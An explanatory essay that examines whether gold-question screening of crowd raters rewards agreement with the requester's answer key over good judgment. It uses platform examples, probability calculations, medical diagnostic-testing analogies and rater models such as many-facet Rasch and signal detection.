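# Whether gold-question screening of raters selects for conformity rather than judgment

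## How gold questions screen raters

Data annotation means attaching labels or scores to material such as news sentences, photographs or chatbot answers. Companies and researchers use the results to train machine-learning systems and to measure how well those systems perform. The person or organisation that commissions the ratings is the *requester*, and the people who supply them are *raters*. Much of the work goes to people the requester never meets, either crowdworkers who pick up small paid tasks on an online platform or contractors at a labelling company. Human ratings used to train, evaluate or check an AI system form an *oversight signal*.

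Requesters cannot watch raters work, so many test them with *gold questions*, which are task items whose answers the requester has fixed in advance. Those answers form the *key*, and a rater's *agreement score* is the share of gold questions on which the rater's answer matches it. *Threshold screening* admits or keeps only the raters whose agreement score reaches a fixed pass mark. This may select the people with the best judgment, but it may also select people who think like the requester and turn away some skilled raters who disagree for good reason.

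Gold questions are about as old as paid crowdsourcing. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2024) cites a 2010 account of using control items with known answers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an early marketplace for small online tasks. Writing such items by hand is slow, so Oleson and colleagues, in *Programmatic Gold* (2011), generated them by program and used them both to test raters and to train them with feedback as they worked. By 2013, tasks with known answers were a common way to measure worker performance in industry, according to *Crowdsourcing Gold-HIT Creation at Scale* (Abraham, Alonso and colleagues, 2013).

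### One job, from quiz to expulsion

A job on CrowdFlower, a platform that later became Figure Eight and then part of the data company Appen, used gold questions both to admit raters and to monitor them. A team of language researchers wanted labels for whether one event started before or after another in 25 news articles. Experts labelled a set of event pairs to serve as the gold questions. Each candidate took a quiz drawn at random from that set, and CrowdFlower admitted only those who scored above 70%. During the paid work, the platform added more gold questions without notice. Raters whose accuracy fell below 70% lost access automatically, and the researchers discarded everything they had submitted. The researchers collected five answers for each decision and took the majority. The job paid one cent per answer, cost about $500 and took about 15 hours.

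The raters who lasted to the end averaged 87% on the gold set. The platform had removed everyone who scored under 70%, so the average would be well above 70% whatever the test measured. The average also provides no information about people who failed the quiz. Individual answers matched the majority answer less often, 78% of the time, perhaps because the gold items were clearer than the rest. The researchers treated the gold score only as a sign of how well raters had understood what the job's owner intended.

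Other platforms use the same design with different numbers. In a sample configuration from Toloka, another crowdsourcing platform, the system starts scoring after about seven control tasks and uses the last ten to calculate accuracy. It imposes a ten-day block on anyone who scores below 75%, so three misses in ten are enough. Scale AI's *Production Workflow* has the same hidden tasks and automatic removal, and AI developers set their own pass marks for the people who rate their models.

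Appen's *Quality Management* lesson describes a system in which raters work through pages of five to ten items, one of which is a gold question, without knowing which one it is. When a rater's score on the gold questions falls below the required level, Appen excludes that rater's judgments, including any dissenting ones, from the final output and replaces them with those of a rater who has stayed above it. Raters who miss a gold question normally see the "correct" answer and the requester's reason for it, so they can learn to decide as the requester does before their score falls too far. High agreement among the remaining raters therefore comes partly from selection and partly from teaching.

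### Why requesters test raters

The most obvious reason to screen raters with gold questions is that some people and programs answer without reading. Toloka's *How to check Tolokers* (2023) warns requesters about robots and cheaters and recommends that control tasks make up at least 1% of all tasks.

In *Understanding Malicious Behavior in Crowdsourcing Platforms*, Gadiraju, Kawase and colleagues (2015) gave a 34-question survey to 1,000 CrowdFlower workers, with some of the platform's usual controls turned off. 432 workers failed at least one of two attention checks with obvious answers. Five experts then sorted the 665 workers whose responses were less than perfect, and classed nearly 60% of the 432 as "fast deceivers", who pasted the survey's title into unrelated boxes or typed strings like "adasd". A requester who skips screening on an open platform can expect many such responses.

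Of the 233 workers who passed both checks but gave imperfect responses, over 20% were "smart deceivers", who followed the form of the instructions but entered irrelevant answers.

Ipeirotis (2011), a computer scientist who studies crowdsourcing, told a workshop that a pass mark gives good workers no reason to exceed it and gets "decent, but useful, workers" fired. He proposed estimating each worker's quality instead, then paying the full rate for work above the requester's specification and a reduced rate for work below it. This keeps imperfect workers' answers in the data for less pay, though estimating quality still requires some standard of correctness.

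### How requesters choose gold questions, and how raters contest them

Appen's *Test Question Best Practices* recommends 50 to 100 gold questions per job. Appen shows a rater each question only once, so a small set limits how much work one person can do. The questions should look exactly like ordinary items, be hard enough to test a rater yet easy enough for anyone following the instructions, and have a balanced spread of answers. Each needs a written reason for its answer. When an item is partly subjective, the requester can accept more than one answer, such as both "slightly positive" and "highly positive" for a tweet that people read differently.

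Appen also tells requesters to skip rows that are too subjective or difficult to make good test questions. This is fair to raters, but it is hard to reconcile with the advice that gold questions should resemble the rest of the data. If the hard rows stay in the job but out of the quiz, the agreement score measures performance only on the easier rows. Scale AI similarly cautions in its *Rapid Quality* documentation that its accuracy figures summarise only the tasks the requester selected for evaluation.

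On at least some platforms, raters can contest the answer key. According to Appen's guide to test questions in its Quality Flow product, a rater can mark a gold question as unfair or incorrect and give a reason. The requester sees what percentage of raters missed each question and what percentage contested it, and can then change the answer or disable the question. Either step updates the scores of everyone who got the question wrong, and raters who were disqualified because of it can return to work.

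Appen's *How to* page on monitoring describes a case in which raters' answers exposed an error in the key. The key labeled a tweet "neutral", but every rater chose "negative". The tweet was plainly negative, so Appen advises the requester to correct the key. If too many raters miss and contest the questions, Appen automatically pauses the job and asks the requester to review them.

The remedy has gaps, however. The requester judges the appeal and can click "Pass Review" to keep a question that many raters have missed or contested. Appen also lets requesters hide the answers, which stops raters from sharing them but also from knowing that there was anything to contest. The largest gap is mistakes that most raters share with the requester. A wrong answer in the key stands out when most raters reject it, as with the tweet. If nine raters in ten make the same mistake as the requester, the question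 looks sound because its miss rate is only 10%, and the rater who answered correctly looks careless.

Toloka's procedure applies to whole tasks. Toloka's *Help! What do I do if I can't complete a task?* explains that once enough raters report a problem with a task, the platform puts a warning on it and notifies the requester. Here too, a single rater who objects has little influence.

### Three raters and a key

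An agreement score mixes different things together, as an invented example shows. A requester wants raters to flag messages that would make a reasonable reader fear physical attack but, in a hurry, writes the answer key by looking for violent words. Ada, Ben and Cleo take the quiz, which has a pass mark of 70%.

| Message | Key | Ada | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "See you at practice tomorrow." | no | no | no | no |
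| "Watch your step around here." | no | no | no | yes |
| "You'll be sorry you voted against me." | no | no | yes | no |
| "Nobody on this street wants you here." | no | no | yes | no |
| "Does your daughter still walk home alone?" (from a stranger) | no | no | yes | yes |
| "I'll kill you if you finish the ice cream, lol." (from a roommate) | yes | yes | yes | no |
| "Come near my brother again and I'll break your arm." | yes | yes | yes | yes |
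| "Pay by Friday or I burn your car." | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Agreement score | | 8 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

Ben flags any message that sounds at all hostile, including jokes. *Severity* is a rater's stable tendency to judge more harshly or leniently than others, whatever the item. Ben's severity is high. *Ability* is how well a rater's judgments track real differences between items, regardless of the rater's threshold for flagging them. Ben may have high ability, because he might do an excellent job if asked to rank the messages from harmless to frightening. Cleo sets her threshold where the requester intended, and she sees that the stranger's question is menacing and the roommate's message is a joke.

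Ada matches every answer in the key, including the two that are wrong. *Conformity* means matching the requester's answers, including wrong or arbitrary ones, more often than accuracy alone would produce. The term describes this pattern regardless of motive. Ada may have guessed what the requester wanted, or she may honestly look for violent words, as the requester did. The second case is a *shared error*, a mistake that the rater and requester make for the same reason and that therefore counts as agreement.

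Only Ada passes the screen. Ben and Cleo are *skilled dissenters*, meaning high-ability raters who disagree with the key because it is wrong, debatable or uses a different threshold. Someone who clicked "no" eight times without reading would also score 62.5%. Appen's advice to balance the answers would help a little, since that person would score only 50% with four yeses and four noes, but it would not help Cleo.

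Behind Cleo's and Ben's lost points lie three kinds of disagreement, which call for different remedies.

**The key is wrong.** Cleo ran into this with the stranger and the roommate. *Key validity* is the share of gold questions, among those that have a right answer, on which the key is right. In the example, that is five of seven, leaving out "Watch your step", which has no right answer. Real keys are probably more accurate, but published labels give some reason for doubt. Klie and colleagues collect estimates of the share of wrong labels in well-known datasets: about 6% in the test portion of CoNLL-2003, which marks names in news text, nearly 24% in TACRED, which marks relations between people and organisations, and up to 30% in the emotion dataset GoEmotions. Those figures are for whole datasets, and a requester can take more care over fifty quiz items.

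Gold questions can penalize good raters even when experts write the answers. *All that Agrees Is Not Gold* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier project on Twitter images in which community members spotted gang-related objects that specially trained social work students had missed. If the students had written the answer key, the community members would have lost points for identifying those objects.

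**The item has no single right answer.** "Watch your step around here" could be a neighbour's remark about ice or an enemy's warning, and the text doesn't show which. Careful raters will disagree, so if the answer key accepts only one reading, some of them will fail arbitrarily. The requester can drop the item, accept both answers or rewrite the task. The CrowdFlower team found that people disagreed a lot about when events end, so they rewrote the task to ask raters to compare only when events start.

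**The rater draws the line elsewhere.** Ben's extra flags on the two hostile but mild messages all differ from the gold answers in the same direction. Klie and colleagues describe a similar pattern in numerical scores. If one rater always scores high and another always scores low, their scores can correlate strongly even though the two hardly ever agree. A requester who knows about the offset can correct for it, but a pass mark counts each departure as an error.

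Whether Ben should fail depends on what the ratings are for. A requester who needs one written policy applied consistently has a fair reason to reject or retrain him. Wang and colleagues, who compared crowd ratings of chatbot safety with labels from a company's trust-and-safety experts, propose treating such gaps as differences in expertise, since the experts know the institution's policy and the crowd knows from experience about harms that a small team may miss. Their proposal is persuasive for contested judgments about harm, but much less so for a rater who has misread a sentence.

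### Who fails?

The empirical question is how many of the raters who fail a gold-question screen are careless, and how many are skilled but disagree with the gold answers.

Gadiraju and colleagues come closest to directly counting the good workers who fail a check. Besides the deceivers, their experts identified "gold standard preys", workers who followed the instructions and gave valid responses but failed a check. These made up just over 6% of the workers they classified, or about 40 people, which would be roughly one in eleven of the 432 who failed. The researchers attributed the failures to inattention, although this group also took longer over the survey, on average, than any other class of failing worker. The ratio does not carry over to quizzes about judgment. Nobody disputes the answer to an attention check, so a skilled rater has hardly any reason to disagree with it. If the check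 instead used eight messages that may or may not be threats, both the number of good raters who fail and their reasons for failing could change a great deal.

Ordinary screening records are poor evidence of whether gold questions select for conformity rather than judgment. Raters who fail the quiz never do the paid work that could be used to judge their ability, and platforms replace the answers of raters expelled later. The evidence is therefore mostly indirect. It comes from probability theory, rater models built for educational testing, reanalyses of rating data, experiments on filters, AI developers' own records, and other fields that score people by agreement.

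## What a pass mark rewards, worked out with probabilities

A rater's probability of reaching a given pass mark depends on how often the rater is right, how often the answer key is right and, above all, whether the two are wrong on the same questions.

### When a higher score means a better rater

Take yes/no questions that each have a right answer. Let p be the rater's accuracy, meaning the share of questions the rater gets right, and let q be key validity. Suppose for now that the errors are independent, so the rater is no more likely to slip where the key is wrong than anywhere else. The rater can match the key because both are right, with probability pq, or because both are wrong, with probability (1 − p)(1 − q). Two wrong answers always match, since a yes/no question has only one wrong answer. The expected agreement score is therefore

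agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

If the key is right 85% of the time, a rater who is right 90% of the time will match it on 78% of questions: 76.5% where both are right and 1.5% where both are wrong. A rater who is always right will match it on 85%.

Each extra point of accuracy adds 2q − 1 points of agreement, or 0.7 points when q is 0.85. This is positive whenever q exceeds one half, so the more accurate of two raters always has the higher expected score, even against a rather bad key. When q is one half, the score carries no information about accuracy, and below that, more accurate raters have lower expected scores. The best theoretical argument for gold questions is that a requester who makes many mistakes can still rank raters correctly, provided the raters don't share those mistakes.

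*How to detect high-performing individuals and groups* (Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues, 2019) derives the same formula with another person's decisions in place of the key. It tests the formula on four datasets with known answers, scoring each person by average agreement with everyone else. The rank correlation between agreement and accuracy was 0.56 for 101 radiologists reading mammograms. It was 0.83 or 0.84 for dermatologists judging skin lesions, forecasters predicting political events and people guessing which of two cities was larger. Twenty to thirty decisions per person were enough to pick out the good performers. A crowd's average is a more favorable benchmark than one requester's key, because individual quirks partly cancel, but these are strong results for a method that uses no right answers.

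The formula extends to questions with more than two options. In *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, Toner and Storkey (2024) studied machine-learning classifiers scored on mislabelled data, which is mathematically the same problem as raters scored against a faulty key. If the key's mistakes fall at random and evenly across the wrong options, measured accuracy is a straight-line function of true accuracy. With ten options, ranking by measured accuracy then stays correct until nearly 90% of the labels are wrong. But they also proved that only this kind of error guarantees a correct ranking for every set of classifiers and every dataset. Requesters' mistakes are seldom so random or even. The requester who wrote the threat quiz by looking for violent words made systematic mistakes, which raters who also look for violent words would repeat.

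### When the rater and the key make the same mistakes

In *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) compare two classifiers scored against labels that are 90% right. A perfect classifier scores 90%. A classifier that is right only 80% of the time can also score 90%, if it repeats every mistake in the labels and errs on another 10% of items. The same applies to human raters scored against an answer key that contains errors.

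A slightly longer formula covers every case in between. Let b be the share of wrongly keyed questions on which the rater nevertheless gives the right answer. Then

agreement = p + (1 − q)(1 − 2b)

The score is the rater's true accuracy, plus a point for every mistake in the key that the rater repeats and minus a point for every one the rater avoids. A more accurate rater scores lower than a less accurate one when the gap in accuracy is smaller than 2(1 − q) times the gap in b. With q at 0.85, that multiplier is 0.3, so a rater who avoids all of the key's mistakes can be almost 30 percentage points more accurate than one who repeats them all and get the lower score.

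Suppose applicants must match the key on at least 27 of 31 yes/no questions to pass. Meta used a test of the same length to choose raters for its Llama 2 language models. Key validity is again assumed to be 0.85, which implies a rate of label error within the range that Klie and colleagues collected for published datasets.

| Applicant | True accuracy | Expected agreement | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
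| Always correct | 100% | 85% | 49% |
| Independent errors | 90% | 78% | 16% |
| Independent errors | 81.5% | 72% | 4% |
| Takes the key's view on 95% of questions | 81.5% | 95% | 98% |

The copier in the last row is right when following a correct key answer (80.75% of questions) or departing from a wrong one (0.75%). "Copier" is shorthand, since such a person may, like Ada, simply think as the requester does. Among the independent raters, the better ones pass more often, as defenders of gold questions expect. But if equal numbers of copiers and always-correct raters apply, about two copiers pass for every always-correct rater.

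These figures assume that each quiz draws its questions at random from a large pool, that answers to different questions are independent, and that nobody learns from feedback. They also assume that the copier is equally likely to depart from the key whether the key's answer is right or wrong. If everyone instead takes the same 31 questions, chance no longer affects the always-correct rater's result, and this rater passes if at least 27 of the key answers are correct and fails otherwise.

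A longer quiz doesn't help. With 310 questions and a pass mark of 270, the always-correct rater's chance of passing drops to about 17%, while the copier passes almost every time. This is because the pass mark, 87%, is higher than key validity, q. Raters with independent errors can't expect to score above q, so they pass only by luck. Lowering the mark to 24 out of 31 lets in the always-correct rater 92% of the time and the independent 81.5% rater 33% of the time. The requester keeps more good raters, but the copier is still the most likely to pass.

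A copier who follows the key on 95% of questions is an extreme case, and repeating far fewer of the key's mistakes can still reverse the ranking. An independent rater with 81.5% accuracy repeats 18.5% of the key's mistakes by chance. A rater of the same accuracy who repeats 39% of them will outscore an independent rater who is right 90% of the time. To outscore a rater who is always right, they would have to repeat about 62%. Ordinary overlap in background could plausibly produce 39%, but 62% probably needs a common rule or common training.

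The ranking can still work in practice without the guarantee, and Toner and Storkey's experiments had mixed results. When 42% of labels were wrong in a systematic pattern, the decision tree that scored best on those labels was 18% less accurate than the best available. But for neural networks, choosing when to stop training by the score on faulty labels worked about as well as using clean ones in 93% of settings. This is only partly reassuring, because each choice was among successive versions of a single network, whereas job applicants can differ a lot in how closely their thinking resembles the requester's.

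Kurvers and colleagues also found that agreement was associated with accuracy on cases where most people were right, but not on "wicked" cases, where most people were wrong. They noted that the whole relationship could break down if errors were correlated within subgroups, though they saw no sign of this in their four datasets.

### Where a better key ranks raters worse

A requester who tries to repair the key by taking the majority of three people's answers to each question can end up scoring a worse classifier above a better one. Resnick and colleagues constructed a case in which one classifier is right on 74% of items and another on 64%. Against a single person's labels, the better one leads by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Against a three-person majority, the worse one leads by about 0.2 points, even though the majority is right more often than one person (81% of the time,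 against 77%).

This happens because the reward for accuracy depends on key validity, which differs from question to question. Where the key is right 90% of the time, each extra point of accuracy adds 0.8 points of agreement. Much of the better classifier's advantage is on divisive questions, where people split 54 to 46 and an extra point adds only 0.08. Majority voting raises the reward on easy questions, where the other classifier does better on one large group, but leaves it close to zero on divisive ones. The reversal is tiny; it is more worrying that a real ten-point difference in accuracy almost disappears from both scores.

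### One score, two different raters

Severity causes a separate problem, even when the key is perfect by the requester's own standard. Suppose the seriousness of messages follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the requester flags everything above 0.

Dora perceives seriousness perfectly, but she is lenient and flags only messages above 0.67. A quarter of all messages fall between 0 and 0.67. The requester flags these and Dora does not, so they agree on 75% of messages.

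Emil draws the line at 0, as the requester does, but his perception is noisy and correlates only 0.71 with the requester's. When two normally distributed quantities have correlation r, the chance that both fall on the same side of their averages is

agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

This gives 50% for r = 0, 75% for r = 0.71 and 100% for r = 1. Dora's score is also 75%, so she and a rater with r = 0.71 each have about an 8% chance of passing the 31-question quiz.

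For the requester's purposes they are very different raters. Telling Dora to flag a little more readily would make her perfect, but no instruction about the threshold would help Emil. *The US Department of Justice stumbles on visual perception* points out that when forensic examiners compare evidence by eye, a verdict alone doesn't show how strong the resemblance looked or how much resemblance the examiner required.

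It is better to score raters separately on the messages the requester flags and the messages the requester leaves alone than to give them one overall score. Dora flags half of the first group and none of the second, while Emil matches the requester 75% of the time on both. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical tests, recommends reporting these two rates separately. According to the FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), overall agreement can look good when one of the two is very low. Even a short quiz can reveal the difference between Dora and Emil. Dora would miss about eight questions out of 31, all by failing to flag a message. If Emil missed eight, the chance that all his errors would be in the same direction is under 1%. Raters who are both lenient and noisy are harder to identify, and assessing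 them requires a statistical model that estimates severity.

Emil's score is ambiguous in another way, because correlation is symmetric. The same 75% agreement would result if Emil judged the messages perfectly and the requester's judgments were noisy, or if each of them correlated 0.84 with the truth and their errors were independent.

Questions with no single right answer also cause arbitrary misses. Suppose three of the 31 messages could reasonably go either way, and that the requester flags when in doubt while a rater with the same understanding does not. The rater uses up three of the four permitted misses only because the two break ties differently. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in selecting AI judges, which are language models that rate other systems' output. They compared five commercial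 models as judges of toxic comments. The judge selected by standard agreement scoring performed 34% worse than the one selected by their method, which allowed for several reasonable answers. They trace the problem partly to forcing raters to pick one option when they consider more than one acceptable. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) reports a related distortion for AI judges of code summaries and other programming text. Where human raters disagree, comparison with a pooled human label often makes the AI judge appear to equal or surpass people.

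### What easy questions fix, and what they leave out

A defender of gold questions has a good reply to all this, which is to use clear-cut items, as Appen advises. Clear items make the key more reliable, and the always-correct rater's chances on the 31-question quiz recover quickly:

| Key validity | Always-correct rater's chance of passing | Largest accuracy lead that shared error can cancel |
|---|---|---|
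| 0.85 | 49% | 30 points |
| 0.90 | 81% | 20 points |
| 0.95 | 98% | 10 points |
| 0.99 | over 99.9% | 2 points |

The copier still passes 98% of the time, but on these questions copying the key is nearly the same as being right. At a validity of 0.99, someone who gives the key's answer on 95% of questions has a true accuracy of 94%.

Clear items also reduce the penalty for severity. If the requester keeps only messages more than one standard deviation from the threshold, in either direction, about a third of messages remain.

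| Agreement with the requester | All messages | Clear-cut messages | Messages left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dora (perfect order, lenient threshold) | 75% | 100% | 63% |
| Emil (same threshold, noisy perception) | 75% | 92% | 67% |

Dora is now certain to pass. The easy items rank the two correctly by ability, which the full range of messages failed to do. But Emil's chance of passing rises from 8% to about 91%, so the pass mark discards most of the information in the scores. Both then work on messages, two thirds of which resemble the ones left out of the quiz. On those, each of them disagrees with the requester at least a third of the time.

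Skilled dissenters therefore pass the easy quiz largely because it contains no items on which they would dissent. The quiz can catch bots, people who aren't reading and people who have badly misunderstood the task, which is what many requesters mainly need. But it can't show who judges borderline cases well, or who shares the requester's blind spots on them. It also doesn't reveal Dora's lenient threshold, so a requester who needs one policy applied consistently can't tell from her result whether she will apply it.

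The medical term for this is *spectrum bias*. Some studies of a new test include only very healthy people and people with severe disease. The FDA cautions that leaving out the difficult cases makes the test look better than it will perform in use.

A trial of a blood test for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows how large the difference can be. McHugh, Snyder and Yager (2019), in *The effect of uncertainty in patient classification on diagnostic performance estimations*, reanalysed its 447 patients, whom a panel of three experts had diagnosed. They measured the chance that the test would score a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. This was 0.887 for the 290 patients on whom all three experts and the treating hospital agreed, and 0.818 for all 447, when the experts had to give a verdict on each. Agreement also varied by illness, and the three experts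 agreed on only 45 of the 93 patients with pneumonia or similar infections.

McHugh and colleagues attribute the drop to the experts' mistakes. When they added random errors to the clear diagnoses, the simulated score fell to 0.815, very close to the real one. Their explanation may well be correct, but a test that did worse on ambiguous patients would show a similar drop. Similarly, a rater's lower score on hard questions may come from a worse answer key, worse judgment or both.

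### How medicine handles a reference that is wrong

Medical researchers have long faced the problem of judging a better test by a worse one. *Using a Web-Based Application to Define the Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests* (Lim, Wannapinij and colleagues, 2013) works through an example with 200 people, half of them ill. The old test detects 80 of the 100 ill people and the new one detects 95. Neither ever gives a false alarm. If researchers treat the old test as the truth, they count the 19 ill people detected only by the new test as false alarms. The new test's specificity, the share of healthy people it correctly clears, then comes out at 84% instead of 100%, and researchers may reject it, even though an exact copy of the old test would have scored 100% on every measure.

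Something like this happened with melioidosis, a bacterial infection. The standard test is culture, which means growing the bacteria from a patient's specimens. An antibody test had a specificity of only 73% against this standard, and researchers discarded it. Lim and colleagues reanalysed results from 320 patients in Thailand with a model that treats every test as fallible. They estimated that culture missed over a third of real cases and that the antibody test's specificity was about 95%. These estimates depend on the model's assumptions, including that culture never gives a false positive.

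High pass marks make the problem worse in medicine too, because they can require more agreement with the reference than its own accuracy supports. McHugh and colleagues calculate that if a reference misclassifies 5% of patients, requiring 99% agreement will reject a perfect test more than 99.999% of the time. On the 31-question quiz, where the pass mark was 87%, the same 5% error rate gave an always-correct rater only a 2% chance of failing.

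The requester's errors distort screening when some applicants share them more than others do. In simulations comparing two tests, *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* found strong bias in the difference between them only when one test's errors correlated strongly with the reference's and the other's did not. The copier and the independent rater differ in the same way. If all applicants shared the requester's errors to the same degree, screening could still rank them fairly well, but everyone it admitted would have the same blind spots.

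When researchers know how often the reference is wrong, they can correct for it. For yes/no questions with independent errors, the agreement formula rearranges to

p = (agreement + q − 1) / (2q − 1)

At a key validity of 0.85, the always-correct rater's 85% converts to 100%, as it should. The copier's 95% converts to 114%, an impossible figure that usefully warns of shared error. Milder sharing gives no such warning. In Resnick and colleagues' example, the 80%-accurate classifier's score would also convert to 100%. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* reviews three correction methods of this kind, all of which require errors to be independent given the patient's true condition.

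Another approach is to use more than one reference. *Diagnostic Accuracy of the Xpert MTB/RIF Assay for Lymph Node Tuberculosis* notes that bacterial culture misses some tuberculosis outside the lungs, which makes the newer Xpert test look less specific than it is. Combining several tests into one reference catches more cases but may add false alarms, so the review compares Xpert with both culture and the combined reference to get a more credible range for its accuracy. A requester could likewise score raters against two answer keys written by people with different views, and look closely at anyone who does well on only one.

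None of these methods can determine the truth from agreement alone. The FDA states that when a new test and an imperfect reference disagree, statistics can't show which is wrong. It also warns that models like the one for melioidosis can fit the same data equally well yet produce very different estimates.

The FDA is particularly critical of *discrepant resolution*, in which researchers recheck only the cases where two tests disagree and assume that the rest are correct. Appen's review of missed and contested gold questions has the same weakness. The FDA's remedy is to also recheck some of the cases where the tests agree, using a trustworthy standard. A requester would do this by giving a random sample of the gold questions that almost everyone "gets right" to someone who has not seen the answer key.

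## Statistical models that separate a rater's severity from ability

Exam boards have long faced the problem that Dora and Emil illustrate. An essay marker may disagree with colleagues because their threshold is different, like Dora's, or because their perception is noisy, like Emil's. Agreement statistics can't show how much error a marker makes or what kind, according to the Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* (2020). Testing specialists therefore use statistical models that describe each rater separately.

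### The many-facet Rasch model

The *many-facet Rasch model* splits each rating into the quality of the work, the difficulty of the criterion and the severity of the rater, all on one scale. Linacre, Wright and Lunz (1990), in *A Facets Model for Judgmental Scoring*, describe an early version for examinations. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, apply a later one to people's ratings of AI output. In its basic form,

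ln(P_k / P_{k−1}) = θ − δ − ρ − τ_k

where

- P_k is the probability that the rater gives rating k, and P_{k−1} is the probability of the rating just below it
- θ is the quality of the output
- δ is the difficulty of the criterion, since accuracy may be harder to achieve than fluency
- ρ is the rater's severity
- τ_k is the threshold for rating k, meaning how hard it is to get a k instead of a k−1

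The units are *logits*, or log-odds. Each extra logit of quality multiplies the odds of the higher rating by about 2.7.

In this example, a chatbot answer of quality 1.5 is scored from 1 to 4 on a criterion of difficulty 0.5, with thresholds at −1.5, 0 and 1.5. For a rater of average severity (0), the log-odds of a 3 over a 2 are 1.5 − 0.5 − 0 − 0 = 1, so a 3 is 2.7 times as likely as a 2. By the same calculation, a 2 is 12.2 times as likely as a 1, and a 4 is 0.6 times as likely as a 3. Scaling the four probabilities to total 100% gives the first column of figures below. The harsh rater has a severity of 1.5, and the central rater has average severity but thresholds at −3, 0 and 3.

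| Rating | Average rater | Harsh rater | Central rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 17.9% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 18.4% | 48.6% | 24.4% |
| 3 | 49.9% | 29.5% | 66.2% |
| 4 | 30.3% | 4.0% | 9.0% |
| Expected rating | 3.1 | 2.2 | 2.8 |

To adjust the harsh rater's scores, the analyst reverses the calculation. An average of 2.2 from this rater over many similar answers corresponds to −0.5 logits. Adding back the severity of 1.5 gives 1.0, for which an average rater's scores would average 3.1. In practice nobody knows the severities in advance, so software estimates them together with the qualities and difficulties, adjusting all of them until each rater's expected total score matches the actual one.

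Some versions of the model give each rater their own thresholds to account for *centrality*, the overuse of the middle of the scale. Widely spaced thresholds make extreme ratings less likely, so the central rater gives a 2 or a 3 about 91% of the time, compared with 68% for the average rater. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish measure centrality by the standard deviation of a rater's thresholds.

Severity can differ widely even among trained specialists. The Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009) analyses 307 essays by learners of German, which 18 trained raters scored on a four-level scale. The gap between the harshest and most lenient rater was 4.64 logits, nearly a third of the gap between the best and worst writers. Raters 10 and 14 gave almost the same average score, 3.48 and 3.45, but rater 10 was lenient and was given weaker essays, while rater 14 was harsh and was given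 stronger ones. For comparable essays, the model estimated their averages at 3.94 and 3.15.

Another pair, raters 3 and 13, gave the same score to only 24% of the essays they shared, though their scores correlated at 0.66. Whenever they disagreed, rater 3 gave the higher score. If rater 13's scores on those essays had been the answer key, rater 3 would have failed any ordinary pass mark, mostly for being lenient.

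Adjusting for severity sometimes reverses a result. Linacre and colleagues studied an examination for technicians who prepare tissue for the microscope. One candidate scored 25 out of 45 from harsh judges and another scored 33 from lenient ones. After adjustment the two were practically level, at 0.43 and 0.41 logits, though a pass mark of 30 on the raw scores would have failed the first and passed the second. But the adjustment changed little for most candidates, with a rank correlation of 0.976 between raw and adjusted scores.

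### Fit statistics and the missing ability parameter

The many-facet Rasch model has no parameter for a rater's ability and assumes that every rater responds equally strongly to differences in quality. A rater who barely responds to those differences, but is neither harsh nor lenient on average, would get a severity near zero and look like an ordinary rater by that measure.

Emil's noise would show up only in *fit statistics*, which compare a rater's ratings with the ones the model predicts. For each rating, the analyst squares its distance from the expected value and divides by the variance the model predicts. If the model holds, the results average about 1. In the example above, a 3 from the average rater contributes about 0.01 and a 1 contributes 8.1. *Outfit* is the average of these figures, so a few very unexpected ratings can dominate it. *Infit* divides the total squared distance by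 the total predicted variance, which reduces the influence of unexpected ratings on very easy or very hard cases. Values well above 1 indicate erratic ratings, and values well below 1 indicate ratings that vary less than the model predicts.

Raters 9 and 15 of the German essays had the same severity, 1.21 logits. Their infit values were 0.81 and 1.39, so rater 15 was much less predictable.

High values can have causes other than poor judgment. In the technicians' examination, the four most lenient judges at first looked erratic, with values between 1.22 and 1.33. When Linacre and colleagues gave each judge separate thresholds, their values were between 0.90 and 1.08. These four had been using the scale differently from the other judges, but fairly consistently. A more serious problem is that the expected ratings depend on quality estimates from the whole pool of raters, so someone who notices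 a flaw that everyone else misses will also get a high value.

A more flexible model adds a parameter for each rater's *discrimination*, meaning how sharply the rater's scores rise with quality. *Rater effects* (Eckes, 2017) introduces a study in which Margaret Wu estimated this parameter using 886 university entrance essays, each scored by two of 20 raters. After Wu left out four raters with extreme values, discrimination was almost unrelated to severity, with a correlation of 0.09.

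Wu concludes that a programme that checks raters against their colleagues may send its best rater for retraining, because a highly discriminating rater gives weak essays lower scores than colleagues do and strong essays higher ones. The reasoning is sound, but the essay data are weaker evidence that this happens. Four raters had discrimination values between 15 and 24, while everyone else was below 5. With only two scores per essay, one rater's scores may dominate the estimate of an essay's quality and then appear to track it almost perfectly. Wu had no information about the raters' backgrounds that could have shown whether these four were really the best.

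### Sensitivity and criterion

*Signal detection theory* offers another way to separate ability from severity. It treats a judgment as two steps. An item first produces an impression of some strength, and the rater then gives a "yes" if the impression exceeds a personal cut-off, the *criterion*. *Sensitivity* is the distance between the average impressions that the two kinds of item produce, in units of the rater's noise. For threatening and harmless messages,

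P(flag a threatening message) = Φ(d − c)

P(flag a harmless message) = Φ(−c)

where d is sensitivity, c is the criterion and Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a value. A lower criterion means more flags.

| | Rater with the better eye | Rater with the better cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Threatening messages flagged | 99.4% | 84.1% |
| Harmless messages flagged | 30.9% | 15.9% |
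| Accuracy, half of messages threatening | 84% | 84% |
| Sensitivity (d) | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.5 | 1.0 |

A pass mark can't distinguish these two raters, but the more able one could reach 93% accuracy by flagging less readily, with a criterion of 1.5. The other rater's criterion is already optimal, so that rater can't exceed 84% without improving in ability.

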